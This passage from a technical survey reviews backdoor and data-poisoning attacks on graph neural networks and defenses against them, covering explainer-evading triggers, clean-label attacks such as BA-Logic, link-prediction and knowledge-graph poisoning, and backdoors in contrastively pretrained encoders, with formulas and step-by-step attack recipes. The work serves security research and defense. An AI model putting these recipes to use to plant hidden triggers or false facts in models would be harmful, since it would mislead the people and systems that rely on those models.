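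GCleaner reduced ASRs from 77 to 100 percent to below 7 percent across SBA, GTA, motif and explainer-placed triggers on four datasets, while accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to give triggered graphs dissimilar embeddings. On the AIDS dataset, this attacker could not maintain both a high ASR and normal accuracy.

### Attacks that mislead explainers

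*Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021) found that GNNExplainer could help reveal the edges added by an evasion attack. It then introduced an attack that changes the prediction while hiding its added edges from the explainer.

Explanations can also change while the prediction stays the same. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang et al., 2024) found that changing two edges could make up to 70 percent of the explanatory edges differ. The original explanatory edges were still in the graph, so the explainer could have chosen them. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler et al., 2024) found that changes optimized against one explainer, PGExplainer, also misled GNNExplainer, Grad-CAM and SubgraphX. Using several explainers may therefore add little protection.

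None of these is a backdoor attack, but Downer and colleagues built one. Their attacker trains a generator to add edges that GNNExplainer gives low mask values, and repeatedly retrains a surrogate on the poisoned graphs. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.79 for random subgraphs to 0.72, while the ASR stayed at a similar level, between 61 and 67 percent. However, the generator targets only the mask values, and the detector also uses other statistics, such as how fast GNNExplainer's loss falls. An attacker who optimized against all seven statistics might do better.

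Other attacks remain untested against these defenses. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists a 2024 attack that preserves the explanatory information in poisoned graphs. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents a clean-label attack that targets how the model reaches its predictions.

### Clean data and running time

XGBD and E-SAGE don't need clean data. Downer and colleagues used 50 clean validation graphs, but 20 worked almost as well. GCleaner's main experiments used 3 percent of the dataset as clean graphs, though 1 percent was enough to keep the ASR below 10 percent. When the clean graphs came from a different dataset, the ASR on AIDS was 9 to 13 percent and accuracy was 88 to 93 percent.

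The choice of explainer largely determines how long detection takes. In XGBD's tests on the AIDS dataset, PGExplainer took 0.63 seconds per graph, GNNExplainer 5.98 and SubgraphX 23.21. Processing all 2,000 molecules one at a time would take about 21 minutes, 3.3 hours and 13 hours, respectively. SubgraphX was the most accurate overall, but PGExplainer was nearly as accurate.

In large graphs, E-SAGE samples a few of each neighbor's neighbors, which cut its running time on OGB-arxiv from 4.62 to 2.43 seconds. If 2.43 seconds is the time for one node, checking the whole graph would take almost five days. RIGBD's ten rounds of random edge deletion took 0.09 seconds on the same graph.

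### Evidence by type of trigger

| Trigger | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraphs and GTA, graph classification | Good | GCleaner works on four datasets; detection alone is less reliable |
| Motifs, graph classification | Good for unlearning, weak for detection | GCleaner keeps the ASR below 6 percent |
| Scattered edge changes (TRAP) | Weak | Detection is only slightly better than flagging everything |
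| GTA and UGBA, node classification | Fairly good | E-SAGE works on three datasets, without adaptive attackers |
| DPGBA | Missing | E-SAGE's tests do not include it |
| Feature triggers | Missing | E-SAGE cuts only edges, and the graph-level tests do not isolate feature changes |
| Clean-label triggers | Weak | The only detection results are below the baseline |
| Triggers trained to evade an explainer | Weak | The one backdoor test targets only part of the detector |

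## Clean-label attacks

Most of the attacks described so far change the labels of the training examples that carry the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds triggers only to examples whose correct label is already the target class, and changes no labels at all. For node classification, the set of poisoned nodes must satisfy

$$V_P \subseteq \{v \in V_L : y_v = y_t\}$$

where $V_L$ is the labeled training set and $y_v$ is the correct label of node v. At test time, the attacker attaches triggers to nodes from other classes, as in any other backdoor attack.

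Clean-label attacks assume that the attacker can add data but cannot change the labels. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of Twitter, where the labels for fake accounts are stored in a protected internal system. The attacker also has fewer nodes to choose from. If Cora has 20 labeled papers per class, the attacker can poison at most 20.

Unlike a clean-label attack, a clean-graph attack changes labels but leaves the nodes, edges and features of the training graph alone. Dai and Sun (2024), in *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only*, consider a dishonest annotator. The annotator uses as the trigger the 5 percent of features whose average in the target class most exceeds their average over all training nodes, then relabels the nodes from other classes that have the highest totals on those features.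 At test time, the attacker sets the same features to the highest values found in the graph.

With 5 percent of the training labels changed, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 91 and 99.8 percent on four citation networks. A clean model might also respond to this trigger, because it consists of real evidence for the target class. The control experiment, which used randomly chosen features, is more convincing evidence that the attack planted a backdoor. Its ASR was 94 percent on Cora and 95 percent on Pubmed, but only 29 percent on Cora_ML, a variant of Cora.

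Some poisoning attacks instead target one test node chosen in advance. They may also leave every label correct, but they need no trigger and give the attacker nothing to reuse on other nodes.

### When the model ignores the trigger

A correctly labeled example already contains evidence for its label, so the model gains little by learning the trigger as well. Suppose the target class is "theory", and a simple model adds two numbers for each paper. The first, s, is the evidence from the paper's own words and citations. The second, w, is the weight the model gives to the trigger when it is present. The probability of "theory" is then

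$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s+w)}}$$

A typical theory paper has s = 4, which gives a probability of 98 percent without a trigger. A typical paper from another class has s = −4, which gives a probability of 2 percent, so the attack succeeds on it only if w is greater than 4. The table shows how much the training loss, −log p, falls if the model learns a weight of 4.

| Poisoned paper, labeled "theory" | s | Loss if w = 0 | Loss if w = 4 | Reduction |
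|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical theory paper | 4 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| Ambiguous theory paper | 0 | 0.69 | 0.018 | 0.68 |
| Paper from another class, falsely labeled | −4 | 4.02 | 0.69 | 3.33 |

Learning the trigger reduces the loss almost 190 times as much on the falsely labeled paper as on the typical theory paper. Training usually also penalizes large weights, and that penalty may outweigh a reduction of 0.018. The model can still give the trigger some weight early in training, before it has learned which words indicate theory.

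Judging by the middle row, one way around the problem is to poison ambiguous examples. Attackers of image classifiers often distort the original content so that the model has to rely on the trigger. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* argues that this is harder on graphs, because heavy distortion would make a node unlike its neighbors.

### Random subgraphs in graph classification

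The first clean-label attack on graph neural networks did not address this difficulty. In *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Xu and Picek (2022) inserted SBA's random subgraph, at its default size and density, only into graphs from the target class. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the ASR was 85 to 88 percent on MUTAG and about 98 percent on NCI1. Accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points.

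Xu and Picek suggest that a graph classifier predicts a class when it detects any of several subgraphs typical of that class, and that it learns the trigger as one more such subgraph. Another possible reason is that the trigger overwrites existing edges, which removes some of the evidence for other classes. Losing these edges could also mislead a clean model, but the experiments do not measure how often it does. The MUTAG result comes from a test set of only about 38 molecules, and the attack applies only to those outside the target class.

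Later researchers are less optimistic about simple triggers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, argue that clean-label attacks are weak because the ordinary structure of target-class graphs overshadows the trigger. Meguro, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Clean Label Backdoor Attack to Graph Neural Networks*, use gradients to choose the trigger's edges. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a naturally occurring type of node as the trigger instead of inserting a conspicuous dense subgraph.

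### Feature triggers in node classification

Two attacks on node classification change only node features, and both are called CGBA. In the 2024 version, from *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, the attacker finds the target-class node with the most links and copies its largest feature values into the same positions in other target-class nodes. The algorithm chooses these other nodes by simply taking the first ones in the training list.

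The experiments compared this with a version that poisons random nodes and changes their labels. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on GraphSAGE, averaged over all target classes. The trigger covers 5 percent of the features, and the poisoning rate is 4 percent.

| Dataset | Labeled training nodes | Clean-label | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 80% | 96% |
| CiteSeer | 120 | 98% | 99% |
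| Pubmed | 60 | 76% | 82% |
| Flickr | 44,625 | 99% | 99% |

Keeping labels correct lowers the attack success rate much more for some classes than for others. For one Cora class, the rate was 48 percent with correct labels and 99 percent with changed ones.

If the poisoning rate refers to labeled nodes, the attacker altered only two or three nodes on Pubmed, which is probably too few correctly labeled examples to teach the model a new association. A clean model would probably also respond to the trigger, since it copies the strongest features of a real member of the target class, but the paper does not test this. On Cora, the trigger covers 72 features, while the average node has only 18 nonzero features, so the attack has to fill most of the trigger with random values.

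Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, choose the poisoned nodes more carefully. They train a GCN on clean data and give each target-class node the score

$$-\bigl(p_t(v) + 0.01 \cdot \deg(v)\bigr)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the model's confidence in the target class. The attacker poisons the highest-scoring nodes, which are ambiguous and have few links. An explainer then finds the most important 5 percent of their features, and a small network learns one fixed set of values for those features. Two penalties keep each poisoned node similar to its neighbors and to its original self.

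Xia and colleagues' attack poisoned 1 to 2 percent of the training nodes and had an attack success rate of 94 to 100 percent on three citation networks and four architectures. Choosing the poisoned nodes at random made the attack less effective. But the attacker trains the trigger to increase the confidence of a clean model, so the attack may work largely as an evasion attack. Xia and colleagues do not report its success rate on a model without a backdoor.

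The comparison with other attacks is also hard to interpret because the paper does not mention excluding test nodes that already belong to the target class. On Pubmed, that class contains 39 percent of the nodes. One rival attack had an ASR of 38.9 percent there, about what a trigger with no effect would achieve on an accurate model.

### How much the model depends on the trigger

*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, from March 2026, first tests older attacks without letting them change labels. On Pubmed with 100 poisoned nodes, the attack success rate was 71 percent for UGBA, 64 percent for DPGBA, 38 percent for GTA and 22 percent for Xu and Picek's random subgraphs. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes raised none of these rates by more than one percentage point.

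To find out why, the researchers ran GNNExplainer on the poisoned nodes and measured what share of the three most important nodes around each one belonged to the trigger. On Cora, the share was 42 percent for UGBA, 34 percent for DPGBA, 21 percent for GTA and 12 percent for random subgraphs. They infer that the model classifies poisoned nodes mainly by their genuine neighbors, as in the first row of the worked example.

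Their own attack, BA-Logic, tries to make the model depend on the trigger. The attacker first trains a GCN on clean data and scores each labeled node in the target class:

$$U(v) = \bigl(1 - p_t(v)\bigr) - \sum_c p_c(v)\,\log p_c(v)$$

The first part of the score is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and the second is high when the model spreads probability evenly across the classes. With two classes, a node scores 1.19 if its correct label has a probability of 50 percent and 0.12 if it has 98 percent. The attacker poisons the nodes with the highest scores.

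A small network then generates a three-node trigger from each node's features. Running GNNExplainer at every training step would be too slow, so the attacker measures the importance of a node u by a gradient:

$$S(u) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat{y}_t}{\partial x_u} \right\rVert_2$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's score for the target class and $x_u$ contains u's features. The generator has to make the trigger nodes more important than the genuine neighbors by a margin T:

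$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_v \max\Bigl(0,\ T - \Bigl(\sum_{u \in g_v} S(u) - \sum_{u \in N(v)} S(u)\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $g_v$ is the trigger attached to $v$, and $N(v)$ contains the clean nodes that affect $v$'s prediction. On Cora, the margin $T$ is 32, so if the trigger nodes have a total importance of 50 and the clean nodes 30, the loss is $32 - (50 - 30) = 12$. Without a fixed margin, the generator could increase the gradients without limit, which would damage the model.

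As in UGBA, training alternates between the surrogate and the generator, but every label in the poisoned graph stays correct. The generator minimizes the sum of the surrogate's loss on the target class, a penalty for edges between dissimilar nodes, and a multiple of $\mathcal{L}_A$.

### The theorem

The paper also offers a bound on the probability that a node with a trigger ends up in the target class:

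$$P(f(v) = y_t) \le 2d\,\exp\left(-\frac{\deg(v)\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert \mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_v}\rVert_2^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

Here d is the number of features, S is the largest feature value, and the two μ vectors are the average features of the target class and of the node's own class. The paper describes γ as the importance of the trigger, so a more important trigger allows a higher success rate.

In the proof, however, γ is the share of the node's neighbors that belong to the trigger. It does not depend on what the model has learned. The bound does not include training labels either, so it cannot explain why attacks become weaker when they leave labels unchanged.

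The bound is also too loose to be useful on Cora. With about 18 words per paper, the squared distance between two class averages is at most about 36. Even with γ at zero, the bound would fall below 100 percent only for a paper with more than 630 links, and the average paper has four. One step of the proof also uses the largest possible value of a distance where it should use the smallest. The evidence for BA-Logic therefore comes from its experiments.

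### Results and budgets

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on a GCN when attacks cannot change labels. The attacker poisoned 100 nodes on Cora and Pubmed and 200 on the other two graphs.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraphs | 18.2% | 22.2% | 0% | 0.01% |
| GTA | 32.5% | 38.8% | 48.1% | 37.2% |
| DPGBA | 59.6% | 64.2% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
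| UGBA | 68.3% | 71.2% | 66.5% | 69.7% |
| BA-Logic | 98.5% | 96.8% | 100% | 98.0% |

BA-Logic lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.8 points in these tests. A version for graph classification had an ASR of 90 to 96 percent on three datasets of molecules and proteins.

The budget on Cora is very large. Dai and Sun count 351 papers in the target class. The experiment held out half the graph, so the attacker altered more than half of the roughly 175 that remained. Tests with smaller budgets are more realistic. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, the ASR was 65 percent for BA-Logic and 15 percent for UGBA. With 50, it was 96 percent for BA-Logic and 63 percent for UGBA. BA-Logic's increase suggests that poisoning contributes a good deal to its success, although a test on a clean model would be better evidence.

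The trigger seems to matter more than the choice of nodes. When UGBA used BA-Logic's node selection rule, its average attack success rate on Cora rose only from 68.3 to 68.9 percent.

The claim that older attacks generally fail with correct labels may be too strong. In the 2024 experiments with copied features, a clean-label version of UGBA had an attack success rate of 82 to 96 percent on Pubmed and almost 100 percent on Flickr. Those tests used different architectures and, on Flickr, probably many more poisoned nodes.

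### Which defenses need a wrong label

Any defense that compares an example's label with its content should have trouble with clean-label attacks. Xu and Picek describe a defense that uses an explainer to find the subgraphs typical of each class, then flags training graphs that lack the subgraphs for their label. Clean-label examples should often pass this check, though they left testing this for later work.

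RIGBD, which removes random edges and looks for predictions that change, also seems to depend on wrong labels, because a correctly labeled node should stay in the target class when it loses its trigger. The BA-Logic paper gives this as the reason RIGBD fails against its attack, but the paper's results on OGB-arxiv do not support that explanation.

| Defense | DPGBA, clean-label | UGBA, clean-label | BA-Logic |
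|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 69.7% | 98.0% |
| Prune | 17.4% | 62.3% | 96.8% |
| RobustGCN | 29.7% | 44.5% | 97.0% |
| GNNGuard | 43.8% | 40.1% | 95.4% |
| RIGBD | 0.01% | 0.19% | 93.2% |

RIGBD stopped the clean-label versions of DPGBA and UGBA almost completely, so correct labels alone do not protect an attack from it. BA-Logic should be easier to detect, because it poisons ambiguous nodes and makes the model depend on the trigger, and both should make predictions less stable when the trigger disappears. The experiments do not show what protects BA-Logic from RIGBD.

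BA-Logic was also tested against four defenses that discourage a model from relying on a few nodes. On OGB-arxiv, its attack success rate was still 80 to 92 percent, and accuracy fell to between 60 and 62 percent.

Prune does not use labels to find suspicious edges, so whether it works depends on what the trigger looks like. Pruning strengthened the copied-feature attack, as it did the feature trigger SPEAR, raising the average ASR on GraphSAGE from 69 to 87 percent on Cora. Praetorian looks for influential or easily reconstructed nodes, and CoGBD compares features with neighborhoods, so both might also find clean-label triggers. But the main attacks in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* all change labels.

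Repairing the model may be harder than finding the poisoned nodes. RIGBD, CoGBD and Praetorian train the final classifier not to predict the recorded labels of suspicious nodes. In a clean-label attack those labels are correct, so the defense could train the model to misclassify real members of the target class. A defender should check accuracy on that class separately, because on a graph with 40 classes, a drop in accuracy on one class may barely change overall accuracy.

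## Link prediction and knowledge graph embeddings

In link prediction, the labels "linked" and "not linked" come from the graph itself. Training usually treats every known edge as an example of "linked" and an equal number of random unconnected pairs as examples of "not linked". An attacker can therefore change a pair's label to "linked" by adding an edge between the two nodes.

In node classification, a trigger can work through a single edge to the attacked node. Link prediction depends on two nodes, so the attacks on ordinary graphs described below attach the trigger to both.

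### Scoring a pair

The graph autoencoder (GAE), a common link predictor, first uses a two-layer GCN to encode each node as a vector z. It then scores a pair by multiplying the two vectors:

$$p(u,v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_u \cdot z_v}}$$

Suppose $z_u$ is (2, −1) and $z_v$ is (−1, 1). Their product is −3, so the probability of a link is 5 percent. An attacker now links a fake node to both, which adds the same vector t = (2, 2) to each. If we ignore the changed weights of the other neighbors, the new product is

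$$(z_u + t)\cdot(z_v + t) = z_u \cdot z_v + t\cdot(z_u + z_v) + \lVert t\rVert^2 = -3 + 2 + 8 = 7$$

and the probability rises to 99.9 percent. The last term is never negative, so a shared neighbor tends to make a link look more likely even to a clean model. This is usually sensible, since people with a mutual friend often know each other. But it means that part of an attack's success may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

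### Link-Backdoor

Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Link-Backdoor*, built a trigger from two fake nodes and the two real nodes of an unlinked pair. The trigger may contain up to five links, which is every possible link among the four nodes except the one the model has to predict. The attack has five steps:

1. Train a link predictor on clean data, so that its gradients are informative.
2. Choose unlinked pairs to poison, connect the fake nodes to them at random, and change the pairs' labels to "linked".
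3. Compute how the squared difference between the model's prediction and "linked" would respond to each possible trigger link and each feature of the fake nodes.
4. Add links with negative gradients and remove links with positive ones. Adjust the features in the same way, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Train the model on the poisoned graph, repeating steps 3 and 4 at intervals.

At test time, the attacker connects the fake nodes to a new pair of nodes in the same pattern. An attacker without access to the model can optimize the trigger on a surrogate model instead. Doing so lowered the average attack success rate by only 2.8 percentage points.

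The experiments used five academic networks, five models and a poisoning rate of 10 percent. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 83 percent, but a version of the attack with random links and randomly chosen real features averaged 61 percent. Much of the difference came from GIC, a model that also groups nodes into clusters, where optimization raised the average ASR from 36 to 91 percent. On the other four models, it rose from 68 to 81 percent. The random version also poisons the training data, so these figures do not separate the effect of the backdoor from the ordinary effect of shared neighbors.

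The attack on GIC was also easier to notice. It lowered the model's AUC (here, the chance that a real link scores higher than an unlinked pair) by an average of 10 points, compared with an average of 2.7 points for the other models.

Most attacks that succeeded also did so narrowly. For models other than GIC, the average predicted probability of a link in successfully attacked pairs was about 55 to 71 percent, depending on the model and dataset. A social network that shows each user only the ten most likely friends might never suggest such a pair.

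Zheng and colleagues also attacked DeepWalk and node2vec, two older methods that learn from random walks instead of message passing. The ASR was about 48 percent, and the AUC for DeepWalk on Cora fell from 87 to 63 percent. They note that the attack can make a model predict false links but can't hide existing ones.

### One node with rare features

*Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (Sun, Dai and Wu, 2024) uses a single fake node as the trigger and needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model. The attacker counts how many nodes have each binary feature and gives the fake node only the rarest ones. In the main setting, the trigger node has 1 percent of the features, which on Cora is 14 rare words. An average paper contains more words than this, but the combination is very unusual.

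The attacker then scores every unlinked pair by its total number of nonzero features:

$$\text{Score}(u, v) = \lVert x_u\rVert_1 + \lVert x_v\rVert_1$$

The pairs with the lowest scores have few features of their own to interfere with the trigger. The attacker links the fake node to both ends of each chosen pair and labels the pair "linked". Choosing pairs at random worked about as well as choosing by score on Cora and CiteSeer, but worse on the two larger networks, CS and Physics.

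The table gives the range of ASRs over GAE and three related models. The Link-Backdoor result for Physics is for GAE only.

| Dataset | Link-Backdoor, 10% poisoned | Single node, 1% poisoned | Single node, 0.2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81–93% | 88–99% | 75–95% |
| CiteSeer | 82–99% | 99–100% | 96–98% |
| CS | 51–69% | 94–99% | 88–96% |
| Physics | 39% | 97–100% | 93–99% |

The single-node attack changed the AUC by at most 1.3 points in these tests. However, the comparison with Link-Backdoor favors the single-node attack. Sun and colleagues copied the Link-Backdoor figures from the original paper, which counts only pairs that the clean model classified correctly. Their own formula counts every triggered pair, including any that the clean model already classified as linked. The AUC does not show how many such pairs there are, because it measures only the order of the scores.

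On Cora, a poisoning rate of 0.2 percent is about five pairs. An attack success rate of up to 95 percent from so few examples may mean that the backdoor is very easy to plant, or that a clean model also responds to the trigger, which the paper does not test.

The poisoning may also be more visible than one would expect from a single node. Because each pair's score is a sum, the same few nodes can appear in many of the lowest-scoring pairs. On Cora, a poisoning rate of 1 percent requires 27 pairs. Eight papers form 28 pairs, and linking them all would create a conspicuous cluster of false citations.

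Both attacks also require false links between existing nodes during training. In a social network, an attacker can connect a fake account to two real users but cannot make those users connect to each other. The attacker could poison pairs of fake accounts instead, but neither paper tests this.

### Changing graphs and recommendations

Some link predictors take a series of graph snapshots and predict the next one. *Dyn-Backdoor* (Chen, Xiong et al., 2021) attacks such models with a trigger that is itself a series of small subgraphs. A recurrent generator produces candidate links for the snapshots. The attacker then uses the link predictor's gradients to find the most influential links and keeps only those.

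The attack can either create or hide a link. To hide a link, it used a trigger size of 5 percent of the number of nodes per snapshot, or about 8 links in a company email network with 167 employees and 101 in a leaked email network with 2,029 people. The attack success rate was above 90 percent in many tests but only 45.5 percent for one model on the larger network, where a simpler gradient-based trigger reached 97 percent.

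The triggers transferred better to some models than to others. In the company network, link-hiding triggers optimized against a model called DDNE succeeded 95 percent of the time on one other model and 27 percent of the time on another. Chen and colleagues also report an attack success rate above 90 percent against a possible defense.

The attacker chooses one link before training and can use the trigger to control predictions about that link at different times. The trigger is reusable, but less so than one that works on any pair of nodes. *LoReTTA* (2025) uses no trigger and instead adds and removes timestamped edges before training to make link prediction worse in general.

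Recommender systems predict links between users and items. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, attach one fake user to all the items that the attacker wants to promote. A small network computes the fake user's vector from the average of those items' vectors. Its training loss for a target user t, a promoted item s and a competing item p is

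$$-\ln \sigma(\hat r_{ts} - \hat r_{tp})$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted rating and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the promoted item's rating is well above the competitor's. A second loss limits how far the attack shifts other items.

According to the abstract, the main result is that 99 percent of target users saw at least half of the promoted items, but according to the introduction, at least half of the target users saw the promoted item in 99 percent of cases. Recommendation quality fell by about 5 percent.

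The attack may be hard to carry out with an ordinary account. The paper's recommender, LightGCN, ignores node features and learns a vector for each user from the links. A customer can choose a fake user's purchases but cannot set its vector. The method also trains the recommender and the trigger generator together, which a customer could not do.

### Knowledge graphs and false facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). An embedding method represents entities and relations as vectors and uses them to predict missing facts. TransE, a simple method of this kind, treats a relation as a movement from the subject to the object:

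$$\text{score}(s, r, o) = -\lVert s + r - o\rVert$$

If Paris is (1, 2) and "capital of" is (3, −1), their sum is (4, 1). With France at (4, 1), the true fact (Paris, capital of, France) gets the best possible score of 0. With Germany at (2, 3), the false fact (Paris, capital of, Germany) scores −2.83. Poisoned training facts that moved Paris to (−1, 4) would raise the false fact's score to 0, but they would also change the scores of other facts about Paris.

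Most attacks on these embeddings change the scores of facts chosen in advance. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) did this to three embedding methods with only a few changes to the graph. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, lower the rank of a true fact by raising the scores of false decoy facts. For example, "married to" works in both directions, so adding (Carol, married to, Alan) also supports (Alan, married to, Carol), which then competes with the true fact about Alan's wife. Attacks based on this symmetry worked on all four models and both datasets tested. *MaSS* (2023) instead injects paths of plausible facts that support the false target fact, and it doesn't require knowledge of the model.

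Attackers can also poison embeddings that several organizations train together while keeping their graphs private. In *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024), the attacker infers which relations the victim's graph contains, then trains a separate model on false facts and gradually introduces its effects through the shared updates. With TransE on one standard dataset, WN18RR, this made the victim's model predict the chosen false facts 100 percent of the time.

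None of these four attacks is strictly a backdoor, because the attacker chooses before training which facts to change and gets no trigger to use on other facts.

### A query pattern as the trigger

*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ROAR, an attack that comes closer to the strict definition. It targets systems that answer questions with several conditions, such as how to mitigate malware that targets certain software and launches a certain attack. The trigger is a pattern within the question, and the attacker wants the system to give a chosen answer to every question that contains it. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) had already described an attack that poisons facts for this purpose.

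The attacker starts with a partial copy of the knowledge graph and trains a surrogate. The next step is to find entity vectors that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \in Q^*}\,\Delta(\phi_q, \phi_{a^*}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q \notin Q^*}\,\Delta(\phi_q, \phi_{[q]})$$

where $Q^*$ contains the questions with the trigger, $\phi_q$ is a question's vector, $a^*$ is the attacker's answer, $[q]$ is the correct answer and Δ is a distance. The two terms correspond to the two aims of any backdoor. The attacker then searches for plausible facts that fit these vectors and publishes them where the graph's owner collects data.

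A second version, an evasion attack, leaves the graph unchanged and adds misleading evidence to each question, for example by making malware show extra symptoms. A third version combines the two. The table shows how often the attacker's answer was among the top five for questions with the trigger.

| Question | Before the attack | Poisoned facts | Misleading evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
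| Software vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Medical diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Medical treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| General facts (Freebase) | 0% | 62% | 73% | 88% |

In the Freebase test, the attacker's target answer to questions about the degree "Doctor of Medicine" was *The Communist Manifesto*. These figures are not ordinary attack success rates, because they count any place in the top five, which is easier to achieve than first place. The attacks reduced the same top-five measure for other questions by at most 4 points.

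The version with poisoned facts meets the strict definition because one pattern works in many questions the attacker has not seen. But ordinary users activate the pattern. With the pattern for Google Chrome vulnerabilities, anyone who asks about them, including the system's owner, could notice the wrong answer.

Xi and colleagues tested two defenses. The first removes the facts that fit the learned vectors worst. Removing 30 percent weakened the attack, but the share of ordinary vulnerability questions with a correct answer in the top five fell from 100 to 72 percent. The attacker chooses facts that fit well, so the filter has to remove many genuine facts to catch the poisoned ones. The second defense trains on questions with misleading evidence added, which helps against such evidence but not against poisoned facts.

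### Do defenses for node classification carry over?

There is little direct evidence on how well defenses work against link prediction backdoors. *DMGNN* (2024), a defense paper, describes existing attacks as mainly targeting graph and node classification, and *BadImplant* (2026) still divides graph backdoors into those two types. The only defense in the Link-Backdoor paper randomly changes 10 percent of the fake nodes' features, which lowered the ASR by 8 points on average. This test is unrealistic because a defender who knew which nodes were fake could delete them. Sun and colleagues test no defense.

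Outlier detection looks promising against a link prediction backdoor whose trigger is a single node with rare features. Those features help the model learn the trigger, but they should also make the node easy to find. Deleting it would detach the trigger from every node pair.

Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes might also work, because the trigger node shares few features with its neighbors. But in link prediction the edges are also the training labels, so deleting a tenth of them would remove many correct examples and teach the model that dissimilar nodes rarely link.

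RIGBD's random edge deletion could detect a trigger that works only when both of its links are present. If each link has a one-half chance of deletion, both survive a round a quarter of the time. But the prediction of a genuine link may also depend on one mutual friend, so this test could raise more false alarms than it does in node classification.

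## Backdoors that must survive later training: contrastive pretraining, graph prompts and continual learning

Many people who use graph neural networks download a pretrained encoder, the part of a network that computes representations, and adapt it to their own task. Others keep updating one model as new kinds of data arrive. An attacker who acts early needs a backdoor that still works after other people have trained the model further, often on classes the attacker has never seen. GTA's attacker, who tampered with pretrained networks, faced a milder version of this problem because they had a sample of the victim's data.

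How hard it is for a backdoor to survive later training depends on what that training changes. The tampered weights stay the same if the user freezes the encoder and trains only a small addition to it, but if the user retrains the whole network, every update could erase part of the backdoor.

### Contrastive pretraining

Graph contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. At each step, it makes two altered copies of the graph, called views, for example by deleting random edges and hiding random features. The encoder learns to give the same node similar representations (embeddings) in both views and to keep different nodes apart. A common loss for node i is

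$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(u_i,\,u'_i)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(u_i,\,u'_i)/\tau} + \sum_{k \ne i} e^{\text{sim}(u_i,\,u'_k)/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ and $u'_i$ are the node's embeddings in the two views, sim is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity, and τ sets how much differences in similarity matter. Suppose a graph has three nodes, τ is 0.5, and node i's two embeddings have a similarity of 0.9. If its similarity to each of the other nodes is 0.1, the loss is 0.34. If one of those similarities rises to 0.9, the loss rises to 0.79.

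The contrastive loss contains no labels, so changing labels doesn't help an attacker. Classes matter only when a user later trains a classifier that assigns different regions of the embedding space to different classes. The attacker must therefore make the encoder place triggered nodes in the region that will belong to the target class.

### GCBA: poisoned data, a tampered encoder or neither

*Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCBA, an attack whose trigger is a single injected node linked to the node under attack. The attack has three variants.

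In the poisoning variant, the attacker publishes an altered training graph without knowing which contrastive method the victim will use. The attacker links trigger nodes to 10 percent of the nodes in the target class, as in a clean-label attack. Random edge deletion can help the attacker. If each of the two views loses 30 percent of its edges, a trigger edge survives in exactly one of them 42 percent of the time. In those cases, the loss pulls the embedding of the triggered node toward that of the same node without a trigger, which really belongs to the target class.

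The attack worked better without this mismatch between views in a test by Zhang and colleagues, although they considered the mismatch the most important part of the mechanism. The ASR was 100 percent when the trigger edge always appeared in both views and 81 percent when it always appeared in just one. The encoder can apparently learn the association just from training on the trigger alongside target-class nodes.

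In the crafting variant, the attacker takes a clean pretrained encoder f, fine-tunes it into a tampered encoder f′ and releases that. This requires some unlabeled nodes and a few members of the target class. The attacker minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\text{sim}\bigl(f'(v \oplus g),\, f'(v_t)\bigr) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\text{sim}\bigl(f'(v),\, f(v)\bigr)$$

where $v \oplus g$ is a node with the trigger attached and $v_t$ is a member of the target class. The first term draws triggered nodes toward the target class, and the second keeps the embeddings of clean nodes close to the originals.

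In the "natural backdoor" variant, the attacker optimizes only the trigger's features and leaves the encoder unchanged. Since the attacker plants nothing in the encoder, this is an evasion attack with a reusable trigger.

The table shows the flipping rate, which is the ASR calculated after excluding nodes that a clean model already puts in the target class. The encoders are trained with GRACE, a contrastive method. The last column gives the share of the trigger node's features that the attacker may change.

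| Variant | Cora | CiteSeer | DBLP | BlogCatalog | Flickr | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
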